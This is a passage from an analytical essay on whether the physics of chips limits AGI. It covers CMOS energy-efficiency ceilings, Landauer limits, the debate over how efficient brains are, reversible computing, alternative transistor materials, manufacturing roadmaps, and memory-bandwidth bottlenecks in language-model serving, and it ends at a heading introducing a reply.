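The right-hand column describes what began in the early 2000s, at the generations called 130 and 90 nanometres. Leakage had become large enough to affect the power use of whole chips, so designers could no longer lower the threshold voltage much. They also had to keep the supply voltage up, because a transistor's speed depends on the difference between the two voltages. Chips were already close to 130 watts, which the National Research Council treats as the limit for air cooling. By the mid-2000s manufacturers had mostly stopped raising clock speeds and were putting several processors on each chip instead.

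Smaller transistors still save energy because they have less capacitance to charge, but they save much less than they did when the voltage was falling too.

### An estimated ceiling for ordinary chips

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient chips could become without changing how they work. It assumes a digital chip that stores bits as electric charge, keeps processor and memory separate, and loses the energy of each switching operation as heat. It considers 4-bit arithmetic because calculations with shorter numbers use less energy.

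Ho and colleagues start from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 370 transistors, which they round down to 300 because a better layout might need fewer. Typically only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle, so one operation takes at least 30 switches. Real chips also need transistors to control the arithmetic, an overhead they estimate is at least tenfold on the H100, and they allow up to 3,000 switches per operation. For the energy of each switch, they multiply the Landauer limit by 10 to 100 for reliability, then widen the range a little to cover other published estimates. Multiplying the energy per switch by the number of switches gives the energy per operation, which corresponds to between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

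Each switch also has to charge a length of wire, which takes energy equal to the wire's capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre has barely changed in 15 years because thinner wires have more resistance and better insulators tend to be brittle. The wires can get shorter as transistors shrink. The shortest wire length in the estimate is based on transistors about 2.5 nanometres wide, roughly five repeating units of a silicon crystal.

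| Input | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches (and wires charged) per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 picofarads | 2 picofarads |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

For wires alone, Ho and colleagues list a range of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. The upper figure is probably an error, because their best-case inputs give 1.3 × 10¹⁹ and they use roughly that value elsewhere in the paper.

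The final model excludes leakage. With the lowest leakage that researchers think possible, a processor with 80 billion transistors would lose less than a ten-thousandth of a watt.

To combine the estimates, they repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and added the energy for transistors and wires. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the true ceiling lies between 9 × 10¹⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶. A multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits in its inputs, so they divide by 16 to get a 16-bit ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times fewer.

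An H100 running at its 16-bit peak uses about 700 watts to do 10¹⁵ operations per second. The same rate would take about 3.4 watts at the 16-bit ceiling and 0.2 watts at the 4-bit ceiling. If Carlsmith's central guess is right and 4-bit numbers are precise enough, the arithmetic for a human mind could run on a hundredth of the brain's power.

The calculation leaves out several things that would raise the power needed. It counts only short wires inside the arithmetic units and ignores traffic to main memory, which takes far more energy per bit. It also assumes that the chip always runs at its peak rate, which real programs don't reach. Some work may also need numbers with more bits.

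The best-case voltage of 0.1 volts also looks too low for an ordinary transistor. Such a transistor needs at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so a swing of 0.1 volts changes the current by a factor of 46 at most. The National Research Council says logic needs a current ratio of around 10,000, which takes at least 0.24 volts. Ho and colleagues reject a theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts for much the same reason. The most optimistic part of their range probably requires a different kind of switch.

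### How much of the room is gone

Rubin does 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² dense 16-bit operations per joule, depending on which of its two power figures is right. The 16-bit ceiling is still 130 to 170 times higher, down from about 200 times originally.

NVIDIA lists 35,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second for Rubin, or 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ per joule, which leaves a gap of a factor of 240 to 310. The gap is wider than at 16 bits because Rubin is only about nine times faster at 4 bits than at 16, while the model assumes 16 times. The rest of the machine also uses power, and NVIDIA plans for up to 227 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Rubins, or about 3,150 watts per GPU. At that power, the rack does slightly fewer 16-bit operations per joule than an H100 chip alone.

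Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports the long-run trend. If that trend had continued from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the central ceiling around 2038. But in four years, 16-bit efficiency has risen by no more than the trend would give in about a year and a half. Most of the recent gain comes from using shorter numbers. Going from 16-bit arithmetic on an H100 to 4-bit on a Rubin gives 11 to 14 times as many operations per joule, but such gains can't continue for long because 4-bit numbers can't be shortened much further.

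Better manufacturing can still reduce the energy chips use. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that in June 2026 IBM announced a process it calls sub-1-nanometre, with up to 70% better energy efficiency than its 2021 predecessor. IBM expects products within about five years. Reaching the minimum energy at 16 bits would take more than nine improvements of that size.

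Peak arithmetic can also understate progress. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compares early Rubin results on one language model with those of the best chips of the previous generation. Per megawatt, Rubin generated about twice as much text at ordinary speeds and about four times as much when each user needed a fast response. Much of the gain came from software and faster memory.

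### Earlier forecasts

Past predictions of chip limits have had mixed results. In the early 2000s, the industry's official roadmap forecast that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. The forecast was reasonable, since leakage had grown from about 0.01% of switching power to about 10% as transistors shrank from 1 micrometre to 100 nanometres. But a 2014 study that Ho and colleagues cite put leakage at less than 2% of processor energy.

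The main change was the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up like a fin so that the gate can wrap around it and control it better. By one calculation, 80 billion transistors of an older flat type would leak 520 watts, about three-quarters of the H100's power budget, while the same number of low-leakage FinFETs would leak about a hundredth of a watt. Fast chips probably leak more, because designers accept some leakage in return for speed. FinFETs brought transistors closer to the thermal switching limit but didn't break it.

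The same roadmap greatly overestimated future clock speeds. Its 2003 edition forecast 22.9 gigahertz for 2013 and 33.4 gigahertz for 2015, but when DeBenedictis checked in 2014, the fastest chips on sale ran at 4 gigahertz.

In 2011 the National Research Council predicted that power would limit the growth of computing performance within a decade. Power did become the main constraint, but performance kept growing quickly for AI, partly because of specialised hardware, which the council had recommended, and partly because operators accepted much hotter chips. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs went from 225 watts in 2012 to 700 watts for the H100, according to MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), and the newest ones rely on liquid cooling.

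A more recent estimate already looks doubtful. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the energy floor for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation and says that chips are approaching it, but Rubin's 4-bit operations take 50 to 65 femtojoules at peak. The floor may still hold for longer numbers, though a limit per operation means little unless it specifies the number format. Michael Frank specified 64-bit operations in 2005, when he calculated that the technology of the day could perform at most about 10 billion of them per joule. Rubin performs 14 to 18 billion per joule, but this doesn't refute his estimate because Rubin uses much newer technology.

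### Are brains already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell, who objected to Byrnes's low estimate of what a mind has to store, thinks the brain is already about as efficient as a practical computer can be. The online post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* includes his summary of his technical claims and a long argument with critics.

Cannell assumes that every computer is made of smaller parts, which can't shrink below a few nanometres. At that size, a part has to use several times the Landauer limit to work reliably. He treats a wire as a row of such parts, each passing the bit to the next, so moving data uses energy at every step. He concludes that the brain is close to the best possible trade-off between size, speed, heat and energy for a 10-watt computer, and that chips are approaching the limits of the same trade-off. If he is right, chips will never be vastly more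 efficient than brains, but they could still match them. Cannell accepts that AI on chips is possible, and expects its advantage to be speed of thought, which would take a great deal of energy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that the brain is within a factor of 1,000 of the thermodynamic limit. Each spike that crosses a synapse releases about 10,000 signalling molecules, which the cell then has to collect again, and thousands of ions flow through the membrane and have to be pumped back. Each step wastes energy. Cannell replies that besides passing on a bit, a synapse multiplies the signal by a stored weight and adjusts the weight, and that an analogue device needs many particles to do this precisely. Yudkowsky answers that this still doesn't explain a 10,000-fold redundancy.

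Both have a point. If the noise is like the sampling error in a poll, 10,000 molecules give a precision of about 1%, or between 6 and 7 bits. That is within the 4 to 8 bits Cannell thinks a synapse needs, but 4 bits would take only about 250 molecules. Cannell's treatment of wires is also doubtful, because the energy to charge a metal wire depends on the voltage and has no fixed minimum per nanometre. Charging three nanometres of typical wire takes about 70 kT at today's 0.7 volts, which fits his argument, but would take only about 6 kT at 0.2 volts.

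The estimated ceiling for chips gives a rough check on Cannell's conclusion that the brain is about as efficient as a chip can get. A 20-watt chip at that ceiling would do about 10¹⁷ 4-bit operations per second, not counting memory. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's range from counting spikes, Cannell is right. If it does 10¹⁵, chips could eventually be about 100 times more efficient than the brain.

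Steven Byrnes thinks the dispute hardly matters for AGI. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A reply to *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a post that relies partly on the Landauer limit, says that even 10,000 times as much power would cost less than the minimum wage in many countries. That seems too generous, since the electricity would cost $20 an hour. Cannell replies to Byrnes that the world produces less than 5 terawatts, enough for at most 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each. He agrees that the supply of chips would run out long before the electricity. Chips are also the larger expense, since Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of what the chip sold for in 2023.

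### Computing without erasing

Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid doing that. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one. An output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs from its outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It passes two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if both of them are 1, so applying it again restores the original bits. A reversible computer can run a calculation forwards, copy the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to clear its working memory without erasing information.

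The circuits must also recover the energy stored on their transistors and wires, which an ordinary chip turns into heat at every switch. "Adiabatic" circuits raise and lower the voltage gradually and return most of the charge to the power supply for reuse. They lose less energy when they run more slowly. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London start-up Vaire Computing, says that halving the clock speed cuts the energy use to a quarter. Twice as many chips could then do the same work for half the power (FirstPrinciples). This would suit AI, because many chips can share its calculations (Quanta Magazine, 2025). But the buyer has to pay for the extra chips, and chips currently cost far more than the electricity.

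Cannell thinks reversible computing has enormous drawbacks. A reversible computer has to keep its intermediate results, which takes more space, and it can't clean up small errors along the way, because correcting an error means erasing it. DeBenedictis is more hopeful. He says that many respected scientists consider reversible computing feasible but challenging, and that it would need new design tools and engineers trained to design with different gates. In 2014 he expected someone to demonstrate logic below 1 kT per operation within a few years. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting adder from 2019 that released 24 kT per junction.

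Vaire has built a test chip, Ice River, using ordinary 22-nanometre silicon manufacturing. Kahn (2025) reported the company's early claim that its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations. The completed chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder, which is consistent with that saving. Earley told eeNews Europe that the logic consisted only of simple adders and shift registers (circuits that move bits along a row) because Vaire had put most of its effort into the part that recycles energy.

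Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's silicon in 2026 as a proof of concept, not a commercial product. Vaire believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. A 30% saving on an adder is very weak evidence for that, but it shows that silicon can recover some of the energy that ordinary chips waste. Conventional designs may still improve a hundredfold, so AI chips probably won't need reversible logic for a long time.

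## Whether other materials would lift the limits

If silicon were the obstacle to AGI, a better semiconductor would remove that obstacle. Germanium is a good test case because charges move through it faster than through silicon, and engineers have been building transistors from it for longer.

### Silicon against germanium

| Property | Silicon | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| Band gap (electronvolts) | 1.1 | 0.67 |
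| Electron mobility (cm² per volt-second) | 1,400 | 3,900 |
| Hole mobility (cm² per volt-second) | 470 | 1,900 |
| Natural oxide | stable, insulates well | unstable, leaves a faulty surface |
| Leakage: charges freed by heat, per cm³ | 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ |

The band gap is the energy needed to free an electron from its bond so that it can carry current. Mobility measures how fast a charge drifts in a given electric field. Holes are the moving electron vacancies that carry current in p-type material. The band gaps and hole mobilities come from *Characterizing Germanium Junction Transistors* (2018), and the other numbers are standard textbook values.

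Germanium is attractive mainly because holes move through it four times as fast as they do through silicon. In silicon, holes are only a third as mobile as electrons, so the p-type transistor is the slower one in every CMOS pair. *Atomic mechanisms of fast diffusion of large atoms in Germanium* (Ye, Gui and Luo, 2018) ranks germanium's hole mobility highest among all known semiconductors. A faster channel carries more current at the same voltage, or the same current at a lower voltage, which saves energy.

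Germanium's drawback is its narrow band gap, which makes transistors leak current. At room temperature, heat frees about 2,000 times as many charges in germanium as in silicon, and they carry current even when the transistor is supposed to be off. *Impact of Junction Depth and Abruptness on the Activation and the Leakage* (2017) describes a second leak, in which electrons tunnel across the gap where the electric field is strong. This can become the largest source of leakage.

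Germanium's surface causes more trouble. Its oxide breaks down into a mixture of compounds and leaves atoms at the boundary with unattached bonds. According to Ye and colleagues, these defects lower the mobility, increase leakage and make the transistor turn off less sharply. Manufacturers no longer rely on silicon's own oxide as the main gate insulator, but *First-Principles Study for Evidence of Low Interface Defect Density at Ge/GeO2 Interfaces* (2009) points out that a film of germanium oxide forms under the newer insulators too. *Diffusion and activation of n-type dopants in germanium* therefore seems too hopeful in arguing that the change makes germanium's bad oxide irrelevant, although some laboratories had made good interfaces with ordinary heat treatment by 2009. Metal contacts to n-type germanium also have a high resistance, which wastes much of the gain in mobility.

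Using a silicon-germanium alloy only in p-type transistors provides some of germanium's benefit, avoids its problems in n-type transistors, and fits existing production lines. In tests reported in *Intrinsic Reliability improvement in Biaxially Strained SiGe p-MOSFETs* (2010), transistors with alloy channels aged better than silicon ones because holes face a higher barrier to entering the insulator. But TSMC reports an 18% performance gain from its alloy channels, which is small compared with the fourfold difference in hole mobility between germanium and silicon. This is presumably partly because contacts and wires account for much of the resistance in such small transistors.

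### Why a new crystal leaves the switching limit in place

The thermal switching limit of 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current depends on the temperature, the charge of an electron and Boltzmann's constant, but not on the material's band gap or mobility. A germanium transistor that works by raising and lowering a barrier therefore also needs at least 60 millivolts, and a real one probably needs more because of its surface defects.

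A better channel can still help because it carries more current once it is on. But it doesn't lower the 0.24-volt minimum that logic needs to keep its on and off states distinct.

The Landauer limit doesn't depend on the material either, but it does depend on the operation, so redesigning a component can lower it. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues calculate in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* that an AND gate with random inputs must release about 0.82 kT of heat per use. For an artificial synapse that stores a value and receives new data only once in 10,000 steps, the minimum is about 0.0006 kT per step, more than a thousand times less, because the synapse rarely overwrites anything. This is a lower bound for an idealised component, and a real one would use far more.

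### Changing the shape of the transistor

Chips kept improving mainly because manufacturers changed the transistor's structure. In the early 2000s they began to strain the silicon, for example by growing silicon-germanium on both sides of a p-type channel. The alloy's larger atoms squeeze the channel, and holes move faster through the distorted crystal. Ye and colleagues wrote in 2018 that strained silicon had reached a plateau.

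The gate insulator came next. From 2007 manufacturers replaced most of the leaky silicon dioxide with "high-k" materials such as hafnium oxide, which can be thicker without weakening the gate's control. FinFETs followed, but their gates cover only three sides of the channel and risk losing control when it is very short, as imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* explains. The newest transistors therefore have a gate that surrounds the channel completely. (imec is a Belgian research centre that works with most of the big chip companies.)

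Manufacturers also use germanium to make these "gate-all-around" transistors. They stack alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etch away the silicon-germanium to leave thin silicon sheets with room for the gate between them.

Markov notes in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* that the 193-nanometre light used to print chips should not be able to draw features much smaller than 69 nanometres. But engineers altered the printing masks to compensate for the blur and used the same light for every generation down to the one called 14 nanometres. The law of diffraction still held, but people had been partly wrong about what it limited.

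### The newest generation and the roadmap

N2, which TSMC has mass-produced since late 2025, is its newest generation in production and its first with gate-all-around transistors. It brought in 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and 8% in the third quarter, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the October call. The "2-nanometre" label is a marketing name, and imec puts the distance between neighbouring gates in this generation at about 48 nanometres.

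Intel's 18A process and TSMC's A16 both deliver power from the back of the wafer. On older chips, power and signal wires share the space above the transistors. Moving the power wires underneath leaves more room for signal wires and shortens the current's path. Sean (2026) reported in November, in *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*, that Intel was shipping such chips, while TSMC was still targeting the end of the year for A16. According to 李's *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*, A16 should use 15–20% less power than the previous process at the same speed.

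Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the planned dimensions for later generations. The cell height in the table is the height of the standard blocks that designers use to build logic. Multiplying it by the gate spacing gives a rough measure of the area that logic takes up.

| Generation | Expected | Gate spacing | Cell height | Area relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
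| N2 | in production | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 0.82 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 0.65 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 0.53 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 0.42 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 0.31 |

The spacing between gates barely shrinks after 2030, and most of the later gains come from stacking the n-type transistor of each pair on top of the p-type one. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* reports that 85% of the lower transistors in its latest test devices survive manufacturing, up from 45%. That is good progress, but the technology is still a long way from a product. These devices still have silicon channels, with silicon-germanium at the source and drain.

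If the whole roadmap is achieved, density will roughly triple by 2038, doubling every seven or eight years, compared with about every two years under Moore's law. Atomic spacing is not yet the obstacle, since Markov puts the limit it imposes at one device per nanometre.

Energy use will also fall slowly. TSMC says that A14 will use 25–30% less power than N2 at the same speed. If a new generation arrived every three years and each saved 30%, chips would need about 14 generations, or some 40 years, to reach the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in scaling, power and cost "have slowed to a crawl", which seems about right for transistors. Better circuit design could close part of the gap sooner.

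### Channels a few atoms thick

Shorter transistors need thinner channels, or the gate loses control and current leaks from source to drain. Silicon sheets thinner than a few nanometres lose much of their mobility because charges scatter off the rough surfaces. Molybdenum disulfide forms smooth sheets three atoms thick, and its wide band gap and heavy electrons reduce tunnelling. Such two-dimensional materials could allow further shrinking, but their transistors still switch by raising and lowering an energy barrier, so at room temperature they need at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage for each tenfold change in current.

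In June 2026 imec, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML presented n-type and p-type transistors made from two-dimensional materials on the 300-millimetre wafers that factories use. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026) reports gates 50 nanometres apart, the same spacing as in Intel's 18A. Tom's Hardware's *Imec, ASML and TSMC build complementary 2D material transistors at 50nm pitch* reports that the gates were 28 nanometres long and 94% of the devices worked. That is a good laboratory result, but it is far too low for a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors. If each transistor has a 94% chance of working, even a 30-transistor adder works only about one time in six.

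Working circuits made from two-dimensional materials are much simpler than silicon chips. A team at Fudan University built a 32-bit processor with 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors (Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025)). Earlier two-dimensional circuits had only a few hundred transistors, but Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 in 1971. *A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer* describes a Penn State machine that uses both n-type and p-type transistors, as CMOS requires. It runs at up to 25 kilohertz, a clock speed about 70,000 times slower than an H100's.

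The main manufacturing problem is that the June 2026 devices relied on films that the team transferred onto the wafer. Manufacturers would much rather grow them in place. Tom's Hardware cites one industry roadmap that has two-dimensional channels arriving as early as 2034 and an imec estimate closer to 2041. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* describes a longer imec roadmap in which development should finish in 2043, with production later.

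Carbon nanotubes are sheets of carbon rolled into cylinders about a nanometre wide. Charges travel along them with few collisions, so a nanotube transistor can pass a large current at a low voltage. In 2025 TSMC showed a p-type nanotube transistor that carried 0.9 milliamps per micrometre of width when on and leaked 20 picoamps when off, a ratio of 45 million. Logic needs a ratio of only about 10,000, so the transistor leaks little enough for logic. The thermal switching limit still applies, so a ratio of 45 million takes at least 0.46 volts on the gate.

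The difficulty is making billions of nanotubes alike. About a third of the tubes produced by ordinary growth methods are metallic and never turn off. A manufacturer has to remove nearly all of those, lay the rest side by side at an even spacing, and make n-type versions as good as the p-type ones. In 2019, engineers at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, more than twice the number in Fudan's chip. Seven years later, imec's published roadmap to 2046 still doesn't include nanotubes.

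### Switches that get around 60 millivolts

Tunnel transistors can avoid the thermal limit. In a tunnel transistor, electrons pass through a thin barrier from a band of filled energy states. The band gap above those states excludes the hottest electrons, which leak over the barrier in an ordinary transistor. A change of less than 60 millivolts in gate voltage can therefore cut the current tenfold. Germanium's narrow band gap, a drawback in ordinary transistors, helps here by making tunnelling easier.

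In late 2024 an MIT team reported tunnel transistors, made from gallium antimonide and indium arsenide, that beat the 60-millivolt limit and carried 0.3 milliamps per micrometre at 0.3 volts. Lowering the operating voltage from 0.7 to 0.3 volts would cut the energy per switch more than fivefold. The MIT transistors carry a third as much current as TSMC's nanotube device, but they run at a lower voltage. It has long been hard to build tunnel transistors that combine a sharp turn-off with a large current, and small defects spoil the turn-off by letting current bypass the tunnelling step. The MIT design is also a vertical wire about 6 nanometres across, made of materials that logic factories don't use.

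Negative-capacitance transistors keep the ordinary channel but add a ferroelectric layer to the gate. Ferroelectric materials have a built-in electrical polarisation that a voltage can flip. Over part of its range, the layer amplifies the gate voltage, so the voltage at the channel changes by more than the voltage the circuit supplies. The channel still needs 60 millivolts, but in principle the gate needs less.

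The most convincing results are more modest. In 2022 a team led from Berkeley put a 2-nanometre stack of hafnium and zirconium oxides on silicon transistors. The stack controlled the channel as well as about 0.65 nanometres of silicon dioxide would. It is a better insulator made from materials that factories already handle, but it doesn't break the thermal limit. Researchers still disagree about whether a gate can amplify voltage reliably at billions of cycles per second without its ferroelectric layer getting stuck in one state.

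### Superconductors and light

Superconducting logic replaces transistors with Josephson junctions, each a thin barrier between two superconductors. The junctions switch in a few trillionths of a second. The wires have no resistance, and at −269 °C the Landauer limit is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. Flipping the memory bit that Amir describes takes 2 × 10⁻²² joules, about five times the limit at that temperature.

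A refrigerator at that temperature uses about 500 watts to remove one watt of heat, which brings the total to about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Today's chips use far more, but that total is within the range Ho and colleagues consider possible for ordinary transistors. Superconducting logic would still save energy in its wires.

Size is a bigger problem, because junctions store information in loops of current, which are hard to shrink. A test circuit from 2017 contained about 800,000 junctions, or about one for every 100,000 transistors in an H100. Markov wrote in 2014 that the most efficient superconducting circuits, which used reversible logic, apparently failed to scale to large sizes.

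Optical computing uses light to multiply numbers, for example by dimming a beam in proportion to a stored weight. Light crosses a chip quickly and doesn't have to charge a wire, so the approach is meant to reduce the energy used by wiring and speed up large multiplications. In April 2025 the company Lightmatter presented a photonic processor that ran standard image and language networks. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts, or 8 × 10¹¹ per joule. The H100, an electronic chip from 2022, performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule at its peak, so the photonic processor was somewhat less efficient.

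Converting numbers into light and back uses much of that power. Beams of light barely affect each other, so optical logic gates are hard to build, and electronics has to store the data and do the rest of the processing. Optical parts also can't be much smaller than a wavelength of light, which is more than ten times the spacing between N2's gates. Light is closer to commercial use for carrying data between chips. TSMC has developed a silicon-based optical link that carries 200 gigabits per second, and planned to begin volume production in 2026.

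### From laboratory to factory

Several of these devices already beat silicon transistors on leakage, operating voltage or energy per switch, so a hard limit on silicon would not be a limit on machines in general.

But a new device would help build AGI only if it could be manufactured by the billion. Even a new silicon generation takes five to seven years to develop and bring to volume production, according to TSMC, and the company expects to spend at least $60 billion on factories and equipment in 2026 alone. It thinks novel materials may come into use in "ten years and beyond". So if AGI needs a new channel material, that implies a long delay, perhaps into the 2040s, rather than impossibility. AI developers would face the same delay if silicon stalled around 2030 and they needed a new material to continue making progress.

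## Moving data, and the claim that chips have stopped improving

A faster transistor helps only if the data it works on arrives in time. *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 essay by Dettmers, builds on this point to argue that AI hardware is almost as good as it will ever get. Dettmers is better placed than most critics to judge how much GPUs can still improve, because he has spent much of his career fitting AI models onto less hardware. He says NVIDIA's chips now use his findings about short number formats.

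### Distance and diminishing returns

Dettmers starts from the premise that computation is physical. A useful computation has to bring scattered information together and then combine it. Smaller transistors make combining information much more efficient, but they help far less with moving it, because the data still has to cross the distance. His example is the cache, the small, fast memory on a processor. Its several levels are made from the same kind of circuit, but the larger ones are slower because their contents lie further from the arithmetic units. He thinks the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, already moves and combines information nearly as well as physics allows, so new designs won't help much.

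He says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. That is true of the delay along a plain wire, because resistance and capacitance both increase with length. The energy grows only in proportion to length, and designers can make the delay do the same by adding amplifiers along the wire.

His next premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources, so each step of the same size takes several times the resources of the one before. His example is physics, where experiments now cost billions and the Large Hadron Collider has mostly ruled theories out. New ideas also have diminishing returns, since most of them refine old ones.

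According to Dettmers, exponential improvement in GPUs long hid this problem from AI developers, who got steady progress for roughly steady spending. He says this ended when GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then manufacturers have added features that each help only once: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that moves data in the background, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Designers can still improve how they connect GPUs within a rack, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. After that only exponentially rising spending could sustain progress, and he expects that to work for only one more year, maybe two.

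The conclusion also depends on what he means by AGI. He includes economically useful physical work, and argues that robots will have little impact because data about the physical world costs too much to collect and factories have already automated the jobs worth automating. None of this is about chips. If he is right, robots would disappoint even with unlimited free computation, and AGI in the cognitive sense could still arrive. (He also calls superintelligence a fantasy, on much the same grounds.)

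Even if every premise about hardware is true, Dettmers's argument lacks an estimate of how much further progress AGI needs. Diminishing returns show only that this progress will cost more. He thinks digital computers are close to a limit similar to the one on human brains. A primate's food supply predicts its number of neurons very closely, he says, and human brains can't get any bigger because a pregnant woman couldn't supply the energy for a larger second brain. But a data centre's energy supply isn't limited to what one body can digest. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, enough for 1.5 billion brains.

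### What it costs to fetch a number

The physical premise is sound. Ho and colleagues, whose ceiling for ordinary chips left out memory traffic, put the energy of a 16-bit operation at about 150 femtojoules and that of fetching a single bit from memory at about 5 picojoules (5,000 femtojoules). Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of one operation on it.

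How much this matters depends on how many times the chip uses each number it fetches. The 40 picojoules needed to fetch one byte could power about 270 operations. The H100 needs a similar number, 295 operations per byte, to keep its arithmetic units busy, so a program that reuses its data less runs slower and uses more energy per operation. With memory and arithmetic both at full speed, memory traffic would use about 134 of the H100's 700 watts and arithmetic about 148. Most of the rest presumably goes to control and to moving data inside the chip.

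Dettmers writes that putting 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) on one chip would be easy but useless, because the memory couldn't keep up. With a Rubin's memory bandwidth, such a chip would have to perform about 450,000 operations on every byte it fetched to run at full speed, so he is right that it would be useless for most purposes. But it wouldn't be easy, because at 150 femtojoules per operation the chip would draw 1.5 megawatts.

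### One user, then many

The von Neumann bottleneck is especially severe for language models. They write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and an ordinary model uses all its weights to produce each one. Suppose a model with 70 billion one-byte weights runs on a single H100. The weights fill 70 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. The chip reads memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read them all about 48 times a second, and a single user gets at most about 48 tokens a second.

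Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which adds up to 6.7 trillion operations per second. Baseten's *GPU Architecture Generations* lists the H100's dense 8-bit peak as 1,979 trillion. The chip is using about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity, and better software can't change that while the chip still has to read every weight for every token. In StationLM's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, Reiner Pope, who runs a chip start-up, describes the time needed to read all the weights as a lower bound on latency, the wait for each token.

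The bottleneck wastes most of an expensive chip's capacity, but the model still produces 48 tokens a second, or about 36 words, which is more than ten times as fast as people speak.

Serving many people at once avoids much of the waste, because the chip fetches a weight once and applies it to every user's next token before fetching another. The table includes only the weights.

| Users served at once | Tokens per second, all users | Share of peak arithmetic | Energy to fetch weights, per token |
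|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0.3% | 2.8 J |
| 10 | 480 | 3% | 0.28 J |
| 100 | 4,800 | 34% | 0.028 J |
| 295 | 14,100 | 100% | 0.009 J |

The arithmetic for one token takes at most about 0.02 joules. For a single user, fetching the weights uses over 130 times that much energy, but with 295 users it uses less than half as much energy per token as the arithmetic.

Real systems can't get all of this gain. Users share the weights, but each user needs a separate key-value cache, a record of the conversation so far that a transformer normally reads again for every new token. If each cache takes 1 gigabyte, the H100 in the example has room for only ten users. It then produces about 420 tokens a second and uses 3% of its peak.

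Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory between them, and the weights still take only 70, which leaves room for 570 users. Together the chips could produce about 24,000 tokens a second, at 21% of peak, if they lost no time exchanging data. Eight chips can therefore serve 57 times as many people as one, each at almost the same speed. This is why Dettmers says large models are cheap to run only for companies with many users.

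Moving data farther takes more energy in any material, including brain tissue, but the bottleneck is mostly a result of design and economics. It is most severe when a very large model serves only one user.

### Fu's reply

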